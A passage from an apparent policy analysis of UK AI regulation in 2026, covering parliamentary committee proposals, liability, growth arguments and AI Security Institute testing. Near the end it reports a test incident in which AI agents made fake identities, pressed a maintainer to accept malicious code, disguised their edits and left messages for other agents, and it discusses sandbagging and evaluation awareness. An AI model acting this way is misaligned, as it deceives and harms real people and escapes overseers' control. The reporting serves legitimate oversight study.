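The committee wants to keep AISI separate from the regulator to protect its access to models and its ability to hire researchers, both of which have depended on its being a technical body that companies cooperate with. An engineer may speak more freely about a model's faults to a scientist than to an inspector who can fine the company. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly proposes making AISI independent of ministers but limiting it to improving tests, promoting international standards, and supporting outside assessments of developers.

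British aviation similarly separates investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. This helps people talk to investigators without fear that the investigators are building a case against them.

But the separation could be weaker in AI. A regulator would need AISI's results to decide whether to stop a model. Developers would know this and might be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. A legal right of access would limit the damage, because AISI could still get the model even if developers became less frank.

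### Five approaches that need each other

The bill and its regulator would be only part of the system. The committee argued that Britain may need five approaches at once because each has limitations on its own.

Targeted laws, such as ministers' bans on particular kinds of abusive image, are precise, but they deal only with harms that someone has already identified. A general statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm is meant to cover the rest, and could apply to dangers that nobody had thought of when MPs passed the law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 similarly makes employers protect people as far as is reasonably practicable, without listing every dangerous machine. The drawback of a general duty is that a developer might not know whether it had done enough until a regulator published guidance or a court decided a case.

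A digital rights framework would give people protections and remedies they could use without waiting for a regulator to act. The committee would also make it a crime to misuse a model to cause harm, an offence aimed at users rather than developers. It wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety because the domestic measures would be hard to apply to laboratories abroad. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention during its G20 presidency.

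The committee leaves the government to work out how all this would fit together and asks it for a strategy covering existing, proposed and new laws, which is a large request. A narrower bill on access, incident reports and the power to stop would be much quicker to write than a general duty or a new system of rights.

### Who else wants binding rules

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face attack on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether companies had to report such incidents. She did not propose a bill, but her questions concerned many of the gaps the committee identified.

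*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) gives the Joint Committee on Human Rights' own reasons for wanting a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, has also proposed a more drastic bill that would ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The business committee's plan is milder, since it would let development continue under supervision.

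In a Lords debate on 4 June, one peer compared AI with nuclear technology (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both have civilian and military uses, but early nuclear research took place in government laboratories, whereas private companies are developing AI. The peer thought this difference, along with Britain's fear of impeding growth, partly explained the reluctance to regulate. The peer also asked why the government hesitated over AI safety when it was willing to legislate across sectors on cyber security.

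Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent evaluation, which gave routine testing support from inside the state. Her comparison with aviation and medicine sets a demanding standard, because companies in both fields generally need approval before putting a new product into use. But she did not endorse the regulator the committee proposed.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed another version, in which a flexible regulator would enforce broad principles on the most advanced AI development. In a later article addressed to the new prime minister, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie suggested that the law start from promises most frontier companies had already made, and make them binding. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, these companies agreed to identify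 and manage risks, test models before deployment and be open with governments about how they had done so. This approach has a practical advantage over writing new rules, because a company would find it awkward to call its own commitments unworkable.

Some developers also want legislation, at least in principle. White's letter to Byrne notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published five principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. This weakens the assumption that any binding rule would drive the companies away, though it doesn't mean Anthropic would welcome a British regulator.

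Public opinion is harder to use as evidence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised, pre-registered study of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured their "willingness to act" on each. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The post adds that the biggest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to London in February 2026.

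These figures show what motivates people, not which laws they want. Someone who would not march about extinction may still favour compulsory testing. A useful poll on the committee's plan would have to mention the possible loss of access to new models, because safety testing is easy to support when the question leaves out its drawbacks.

### Objections to the proposal

A regulator of frontier AI has to know which models the law covers, and any fixed threshold will soon be out of date. If the threshold were based on the computing power used in training, developers might later reach the same abilities with less. If it were based on abilities, someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law covered it. Letting companies classify their own models would bring back the problem the committee wants to solve.

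Experts also disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them, as Rough (2026) explained in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs. The usual reply is to put principles in the law and let the regulator revise the thresholds, which is roughly what Ritchie and colleagues propose. This is sensible, but it has a drawback for a committee that wants elected politicians to decide which risks society should accept, because the more often the thresholds change, the more of that decision passes to officials.

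Staffing is a more immediate difficulty. The committee itself says that AI safety "cannot be managed" unless the government assembles the right skills. Few people can judge a frontier model, AI companies want them too, and a new regulator could end up recruiting from AISI. The regulator could reduce the problem by leaving technical testing to AISI and hiring mainly lawyers, inspectors and risk specialists, but it would still need some people who could tell when a developer's evidence was weak.

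Those people may also have ties to the industry. In her letter, Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Rules on outside jobs and a waiting period before joining a developer would help, although they would make recruitment even harder.

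Another objection is that a law would mostly burden the companies that already cooperate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). Mistral came last even though the EU has the most developed rules, so a law evidently does not make every local company careful. But this is weaker evidence against a law than it seems, because the EU could not yet fine model developers when the index came out in July.

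The changes in the institute's ranking help the case for a law, although the institute campaigns for AI regulation and its grades are reviewers' judgments. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, which suggests that a company's voluntary practices can get worse. A legal minimum would matter most for a company whose practices were getting worse, if Britain could enforce it.

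### The government's response so far

The government had not published a formal reply by 6 December. Ministers have two months to answer a committee report (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), so the reply is due by 18 January 2027.

Burnham gave a partial answer at the Liaison Committee on 30 November, when Byrne asked about AI that improves AI. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The prime minister read from a letter that AISI had written the day before. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham then set out four principles:

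- people should keep control at every level, and be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers should be open about what they know of the risks and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage the risks
- AI should serve good ends, with models in the hands of good actors and out of reach of bad ones

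Byrne told Burnham that these principles echoed many of the report's own. Several do match gaps the report identified, especially those on incident reporting, verification and the ability to intervene. Taken literally, keeping models from bad actors would also be hard to reconcile with releasing the most dangerous ones as open weights. But Burnham did not mention liability or whistleblowers, and the principles were not a plan for a British bill. He called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

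Burnham also said that the leading laboratories had taken part in the conversations behind the announcement, and that some people in the field thought intervention was needed. Six days later Reynolds rejected a law on compulsory testing. The government has therefore accepted part of the committee's account of the problem, but not its proposal for a regulator.

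## The cases for a wider rights law and for fewer rules

The business committee and the ministers it criticises disagree about remedies, but both focus on what the most capable models might do. Two other camps find this focus too narrow. A joint committee of MPs and peers, supported by human rights campaigners, wants a law that also covers everyday AI, because AI already helps to decide who gets hired, who faces a benefit fraud check and whom the police stop. Industry bodies, start-ups and free-market critics want fewer rules because they think Britain is more likely to suffer from using too little AI than from using dangerous AI.

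### Opaque systems and scattered regulators

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) makes the fullest case for a rights law. The committee published it on 14 September after an inquiry of more than a year. The committee has six members from each House, and three of the twelve are Conservatives.

The committee first argues that AI decisions are opaque. A machine learning system finds patterns in old data and applies them to new cases, so even its developer may be unable to explain why it rejected one applicant and accepted another. The applicant may not know that AI was involved. A faulty system can also repeat its mistake on thousands of people before anybody notices. The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that affect Black and minority ethnic people most, and about systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without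 reasonable cause.

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. On 25 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, told the minister Kanishka Narayan that three regulators had admitted they could not stop anyone from using a new AI product (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan replied that most regulators check compliance after release, as they do with other technologies, and that AISI's testing adds some scrutiny beforehand.

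Narayan also argued that the same legal duties apply whether an organisation uses AI or linear regression, a much older statistical method. One of the committee's examples partly supports him. In 2024 an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to identify possible benefit fraud turned out to produce discriminatory results. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or a linear regression, but the distinction hardly mattered to the people it flagged. However, existing law did not help until somebody outside government noticed the problem. Lord Murray, another member, said it had come to the government's attention only because campaign groups challenged it.

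In 2023 MPs asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. Dame Chi Onwurah, a guest at the February session, asked Narayan whether anyone had completed it. He said he had not seen a single analysis covering all of AI. His department had looked for gaps in online safety, found one concerning chatbots and sought powers to close it, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done the same. Ministers therefore had little basis for saying that existing law was enough across the economy.

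On 4 February the regulators named a lack of resources as their greatest hurdle and warned that legal powers alone could not deal with AI's ethical harms. Their evidence helps the committee less than it might seem to, because a new regulator with the same shortage of money and specialists would be little improvement.

### Passing liability down the chain

The committee thinks large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. Deployers often have less money and power than developers and are less able to find faults.

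Developers can do this mainly through contracts. Their terms might cap what they will pay if a model fails, or make the customer responsible for checking everything the model produces. A small business can rarely negotiate different terms with a company that has millions of customers.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, covered the same ground this summer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law*, reported on its final statement on 11 August. The taskforce expects contract to be the main way of dividing liability along an AI supply chain, with negligence filling in where there is no contract, as the law firm Freshfields explains. On negligence, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, by the technology lawyers' society SCL, gives the taskforce's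 view of who is exposed:

- careless users of AI are likely to be liable for harm they could have foreseen
- developers of narrow tools for a specific task may often owe a duty of care
- foundation model developers will generally be less exposed if the harm comes from a use they could not foresee or that somebody else tested badly

This is close to the committee's own description of who bears the risk, but the two bodies differ on whether it is a problem. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the taskforce thinks existing law can resolve most AI liability disputes without new legislation. But the taskforce was considering how a court would decide a case, while the committee was also concerned with people who never get to court.

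Some victims are already fairly well placed to sue. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, so the patient knows whom to sue. The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

### A rejected tenant

In a hypothetical case, a nurse applies to rent a flat. The letting agent ranks applicants with a program that a small British company built on an American developer's foundation model. The program treats gaps in employment as a warning sign, so it marks down women who have taken time off to raise children. The agent tells the nurse in a standard email that it has chosen someone else.

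Her first difficulty is finding out that a machine was involved. Data protection law requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and to let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. But an employee of the agent clicked a button to confirm the ranking, and the agent says this made it a human decision. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that a human's mere presence is not meaningful involvement, and wants the law to be clearer. Narayan was asked in February how anyone monitored these safeguards in practice, and offered to write to the committee.

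If she asks for her data and learns about the program, she could bring a discrimination claim against the agent under the Equality Act 2010. The agent would have to disprove discrimination only if she first produced facts suggesting it, and all she has is one rejection. To show a pattern, she would need to know how the program ranked other applicants, which the agent may never have checked.

The agent blames the software company for the program, and the software company blames the developer for the model. Both may be partly right, since the developer trained the model, the software company specified what it should look for, and the agent chose how much weight to give the ranking. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) warns that establishing who controlled an output may be much harder with AI than with conventional technology. The nurse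 has no contract with the software company or the developer. If she sued the developer for negligence, it could reply that it had not foreseen this use. English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

She could complain to the data protection regulator about the processing and to the equality regulator about discrimination, but neither regulator could have blocked the program beforehand. The Human Rights Act would not help her directly, because it binds public authorities and the agent is a private business.

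A lawyer would probably advise her to sue the agent. Ministers can fairly say that the law gives her someone to sue, since organisations that deploy AI remain accountable for discriminatory results. But the agent knows the least about the fault, and even if she won, the developer might have no reason to fix it.

### The committee's AI bill

Under the committee's bill, everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence against unacceptable risks to human rights. The duty would depend on an organisation's role and how serious the risk was. In the nurse's case, the developer might have to test the model for common kinds of bias and publish its weaknesses. The software company might have to test the program on realistic applications, and the agent might have to check the results for patterns. The nurse would also have a right to know that the agent had used AI, and to an explanation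 she could understand.

These duties would give her much better evidence but would not automatically bring her compensation. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) goes further, proposing to reverse the burden of proof for victims of algorithmic discrimination. The software company and the agent would then have to show that their systems were fair, which they could do more easily than the nurse could show that the systems were unfair.

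The bill would ban certain uses. According to Rijo, the committee's list includes subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data such as facial scans. Other systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The bill would set lighter duties for simple administrative tools and shopping assistants.

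The committee would also ban the development of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including AI able to evade human control, and it wants a public consultation on the exact prohibitions. A law about everyday harms would therefore also cover the most extreme frontier risk, more strictly than the business committee proposes. The ban would have the same practical difficulty as any threshold based on a model's abilities.

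A single statutory regulator would take complaints, write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish offenders, and could withdraw systems from the market. Its job would be much larger than supervising a few frontier developers, because it would oversee thousands of organisations that merely use AI. The committee would put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to the codes.

The bill would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed but not ratified. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to this in February, but said it was still an open question whether the obligations would extend to all private companies.

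Ministers missed the 14 November 2026 deadline for replying to the report. Three days later, ten campaigners and academics wrote to Burnham to complain. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) went online on 1 December, still saying that the government had not responded, and no reply seems to have appeared since. The signatories want the committee's main proposals adopted without exemptions that would weaken people's rights. One of them, Privacy International (2025), had told the inquiry that in more than 30 years it had never seen a technology deployed in Britain with "this level of abandon".

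### From the Lords report to the Action Plan

In February 2024, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that British policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, SCL reported. People who want fewer rules often make the same argument. The committee considered fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated, and warned that Britain would lose influence and come to depend on foreign technology companies unless it paid more attention to AI's opportunities. It wanted more computing power, better skills, support for start-ups, and a study of whether the state should have its own language model.

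But the same report argued for different priorities more than for deregulation. It recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, also lists among the report's recommendations powers for some regulators to investigate and impose sanctions, and a legal review of liability. The peers wanted Britain to regulate proportionately and to prioritise accredited standards and common auditing methods, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024).

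The peers also warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. This remains one of the better arguments for caution about a broad law. A company with hundreds of lawyers can afford an approval process that would put a new competitor out of business, and may even welcome it.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was closer to a case for fewer rules. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who later joined Anthropic, wrote it for the Labour government, which agreed to take forward its 50 recommendations. Most of them concerned computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford described Britain's approach to regulation as a strength compared with more regulated countries and advised ministers to preserve it. He also wanted regulators to report every year on how they had enabled growth through AI, and a year later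 the technology secretary asked 19 of them to do much the same.

If that failed, Clifford suggested a central body with a higher tolerance of risk. It could license trials of AI products, overriding a sector's rules, and take on liability for the risks. People harmed in a trial would know whom to sue, but the public would pay for the developer's mistakes.

Clifford supported AISI and did not argue for leaving frontier models alone. In the same month, the government agreed with MPs that AI-specific legislation was necessary and promised to consult on it soon, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The government went ahead with the growth plan but not the frontier bill. In October 2025 a witness complained to Parliament that the plan contained little on reducing risks and did not mention human rights, and that the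 expected bill would be too narrow to deal with systems already in use.

### What businesses are asking for

The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young technology companies, wants to use the AI Growth Lab to find and dismantle laws that inhibit growth, according to MLex's *UK should rush out AI sandboxes to allow startups to flourish* (2026). The lab is a planned sandbox where companies could test AI products under relaxed rules. Narayan said in February that its design was unfinished. He had consulted on which rules it should never relax, and mentioned human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property.

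Other industry bodies mainly want the government not to add rules. ACT, which represents app developers, praises Britain for avoiding broad rules across all sectors. It also wants clearer copyright rules and oversight based on risk, so it wants certainty as much as freedom. City AM's *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI* makes the free-market argument that start-ups will fall behind and investment will go elsewhere unless Britain keeps pace with its competitors. That article was about copyright, and a copyright rule can decide whether a company may train a model in Britain at all. A duty to check a recruitment tool for bias is much less likely to drive a company abroad.

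In November the British Chambers of Commerce (2026) published essays on how Britain could become an "AI Adoption Superpower", with a foreword by Narayan. One contributor, Alexandra Mousavizadeh of the research company Evident, argues that Britain should compete by applying AI throughout its economy, not solely by building the largest frontier models. According to the introduction, the essays share the argument that successful adoption depends on leadership, organisational change, skills, investment and trust, a list that does not include lighter regulation. Catherine Wilks of the accountants BDO asks why enthusiasm for AI has not always produced financial returns, and suggests judging projects against business objectives instead of counting experiments. If companies struggle to profit from AI that they are already free to use, removing rules will not help them much.

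The government no longer presents growth and safety as competing goals. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, argues that the economic benefits depend on infrastructure and businesses that can withstand AI-enabled threats. The package includes £120 million more for AISI and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, but no new rights for people harmed by AI decisions.

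### How firm the growth figures are

The case for fewer rules depends on AI being worth a great deal to the economy. When ministers launched the Action Plan, they cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth an average of up to £47 billion a year over a decade. The business committee uses a slightly lower figure of £38 billion, which comes from the top of an OECD range. By the same calculation, the bottom of that range would be worth about £12 billion a year.

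These projections depend on how widely organisations adopt AI and what they do with it, and economists' estimates have differed greatly. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. Models have improved so much since then that this is probably too low, but that improvement is not evidence of how quickly a hospital or a builder's merchant will reorganise its work around them.

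More seriously, none of these figures compares Britain with and without an AI law. Even if AI adds £38 billion a year, the committee's bill might reduce that by a tenth, have no measurable effect or increase it.

The Startup Coalition has firmer numbers on a different question, how much money British AI has attracted. Computer Weekly reports that, according to the coalition's index, leading British AI companies have raised more than £20 billion in private capital and are together worth over £45 billion. Government grants came to £456.5 million, or 2.2% of the private total. Investors have evidently been willing to back British AI under the present rules. The coalition also judges Britain a better place to build AI than anywhere else in Europe but far behind the United States. That fits the view that lighter rules help, but the United States also has far more venture capital and a much larger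 home market.

### Rights, growth and the small firm

The Joint Committee denies that rights and growth conflict, and quotes a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." This is weak evidence. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who introduced an AI bill in 2023, makes a more practical, economic case for legislation. He argues that the present mixture of voluntary and partial rules fails to make the most of AI's potential in Britain (Holmes, 2026). For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool sooner if it knew what the supplier had to test and who would pay for a mistake. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect any better than they have measured the cost of regulation.

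Supporters of lighter rules can reply that delay also hurts people. The taskforce said that professionals may be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. If a regulator took a year to approve a tool that finds tumours earlier, some patients would be worse off and would probably never know. This is a good argument against requiring prior approval too widely, but a much weaker one against telling people that an organisation has used AI to make a decision about them.

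They also say that small companies would bear the cost, but the committee's bill might affect these companies differently. The letting agent would probably gain, because the developer and the software company would have to share responsibilities that now fall mostly on the agent. It is less clear whether the software company would gain. The Startup Coalition counts 388 start-ups in business services alone, and many of the companies it represents probably build on other firms' models. They would have to document and test their own products, but they should also get better information from the developers they depend on. Whether they benefited overall would depend on how much the regulator required of a company with ten employees, which the committee would leave largely to the codes of practice.

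## Whether voluntary testing tells the government enough

Ministers need to know what the models can do to judge whether Britain needs a frontier AI law, and AISI is their main source of this information. Its work has given them a good understanding of how fast dangerous abilities are growing. They know less about any particular model when it is released, because the developer decides whether AISI sees it beforehand. They know least about what happens inside the laboratories, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

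### Money, staff and agreements

In June 2026 AISI put its budget at £66 million a year. It had more than 100 technical staff and had set aside over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. In October the Treasury promised another £120 million for research, technical standards and testing new systems. If AISI spent that money over three years, for example, its annual budget would rise by about 60%.

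Some of the money for AISI's wider research comes from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, an AISI fund for research on making AI act as its designers intend. With contributions from Microsoft and others, the fund has passed £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic are also supporting a separate government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This support does not pay AISI to test particular models, but it gives the government more reasons to stay on good terms with companies it may need to criticise.

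AISI gets access to closed models through voluntary agreements with the main laboratories, as Shepparton News noted. AISI says it also has a new memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do and gives neither a right to sue. The government told Parliament in 2025 that its testing relied on the strength of these partnerships, and that it needed to scrutinise all models regardless of jurisdiction.

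AISI can test a model without the developer's consent only if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download it. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI reported that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. AISI does not have to negotiate for access to open-weight models, but criminals can often download them too by the time testing starts.

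### How one model went through the system

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good example of testing with a cooperative developer. Anthropic held the model back from general release because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. AISI received a preview, and the British government was the only one outside the United States known to have one, according to the Financial Times' *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks*.

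When AISI receives a model for cyber testing, its staff turn it into an agent and run it inside virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software that keep the agent away from AISI's other systems. As a trusted partner, AISI can also turn off the developer's filters. The public version might refuse to attack a network, but AISI wants to know what the model could do if the refusals failed.

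The agent then attempts two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, it must find a protected piece of data. On a cyber range, which is a simulated network, it must combine many steps, as a real intruder would. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

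Narayan said in April that AISI's researchers had found Anthropic's model to be the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", and the first to complete their range in full. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported this, along with plans for finance chiefs from the Bank of England and the Treasury to discuss the threat the following week. Ministers also wrote to business leaders that month about the new models' ability to hack. The government therefore acted quickly on the test result, though its action was to warn possible victims.

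AISI updated its findings on 13 May. By then, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, Mythos had succeeded in six of ten attempts at a cyber range called The Last Ones and had become the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, if the attempts were independent. Even the lower figure would be alarming, because an attacker can try again.

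AISI began publishing results at this level of detail fairly recently. For its first two years, it shared them mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Abilities, safeguards and conduct

A model can have dangerous abilities and strong safeguards, or modest abilities and a habit of ignoring instructions. AISI therefore tests these things separately.

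AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of research on more than 30 systems, in areas that included cyber, chemistry and biology. AI CERTs, a training company, picked out some of the figures:

- By 2025 models succeeded at 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, meaning those suited to a beginner in the profession.
- The length of cyber task that a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a limit of one hour would become eight hours after two years.
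- Models completed software tasks that would take a person an hour in 40% of trials.

These figures were soon out of date. Within five months Mythos was completing whole simulated attacks, so a yearly report is too slow to be the government's main warning. It is more useful for showing the direction of change and giving people outside government a way to check ministers' claims.

AISI has also measured how long companies can restrict access to a dangerous ability before open-weight models have it too. In 2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap has not changed, open-weight models would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Early access to a closed model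 therefore gives Britain a few months to repair its defences.

The biology results are harder to reduce to a single number. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions abilities that surpass those of experts. That is worrying, but giving better laboratory advice than an expert does not necessarily enable a novice to do the work. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether leading coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited published information. Some developers restrict such tools to approved users, which would achieve little if an agent could rebuild them from a scientific paper.

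Safeguard tests measure how well a system's protections hold against a skilled person who wants harmful help. In another October study, AISI tested whether leaving hazardous data out of training could make open-weight protein models safer, and found that it selectively reduced the models' hazardous capabilities. But AISI thinks the protection from data filtering may not last. Specialists also still found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system in the Trends Report, though this took them longer than before.

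The last kind of test checks whether a model acts as intended when nobody is trying to misuse it. AISI puts an agent in a realistic situation and checks whether it respects the limits of its task. It also tests the monitors that companies use to watch their own agents. These results are the hardest to interpret, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. It might also deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. AI CERTs reports that evaluators now vary their prompts and monitor how models use tools to guard against this.

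### The test that reached real people

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later.

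AISI had meant to compare an old cyber range with a new one by putting seven models through the same challenge, in 122 runs altogether. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

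Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort. The Mythos agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the malicious code. When somebody publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people and left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used those messages.

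The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. It had not previously seen risks of autonomy and deception appear this clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

The report also describes weaknesses in AISI's own precautions. AISI had deliberately given the agent open internet access to download tools, so the agent did not need to escape from its test environment. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave other people's systems alone, because it had assumed models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear solvable only by going outside the intended task. That explains only part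 of the behaviour, since agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed.

Nobody was monitoring the runs with a system designed to catch this misconduct, which began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring set off the alert. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It promised tighter network controls, monitoring during tests and checks that every task has a legitimate solution, and planned an independent review by METR.

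AISI listed its own mistakes, which makes it hard to believe that this was a stunt to advertise how powerful the developers' tools were, as Pinsent Masons reported some commentators suspected. The more serious worry is that AISI routinely handles dangerous models with some of their protections removed. Before handing over a model, a developer could reasonably ask how well AISI would contain it, and a law compelling access would probably have to set security standards for the testers too.

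AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the challenge in a simulation and studied the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The researchers saw similar problems in other companies' models, though less often.

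These findings make it harder for a developer to dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI on the basic facts and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. AISI had observed that newer Claude models said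 more often that they were in a test. If awareness is the main reason, a good result before release is weaker evidence of how a model will behave afterwards, and giving AISI a legal right of access would not solve that problem.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI gave its broadest warning in a four-page letter to Burnham, which the government published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement.

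The directors also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Rapid progress and weak safety methods would each be less worrying without the other. Together, they led the directors to conclude that AI could outrun human control, and Burnham read that conclusion to MPs.

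The directors remained highly uncertain about this, with good reason. A laboratory can write most of its code with AI and still have to wait for scarce computing power, slow experiments or a researcher's decision about what to try next. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic covers only one company and well-specified tasks. Burnham, the prime minister, was a little less cautious. He told MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months", according to the transcript that Byrne published.

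The letter shows that AISI can give ministers unwelcome news and have them listen. But voluntary testing is weakest on the letter's subject. AISI can measure how well a model does research tasks. To measure how much AI is speeding up a company's work, it would need internal records of experiments, staff time and computing use, which it has no power to demand. The independent experts Burnham suggested placing inside the laboratories would help if the companies agreed to show them those records.

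### Models that AISI did not see in time

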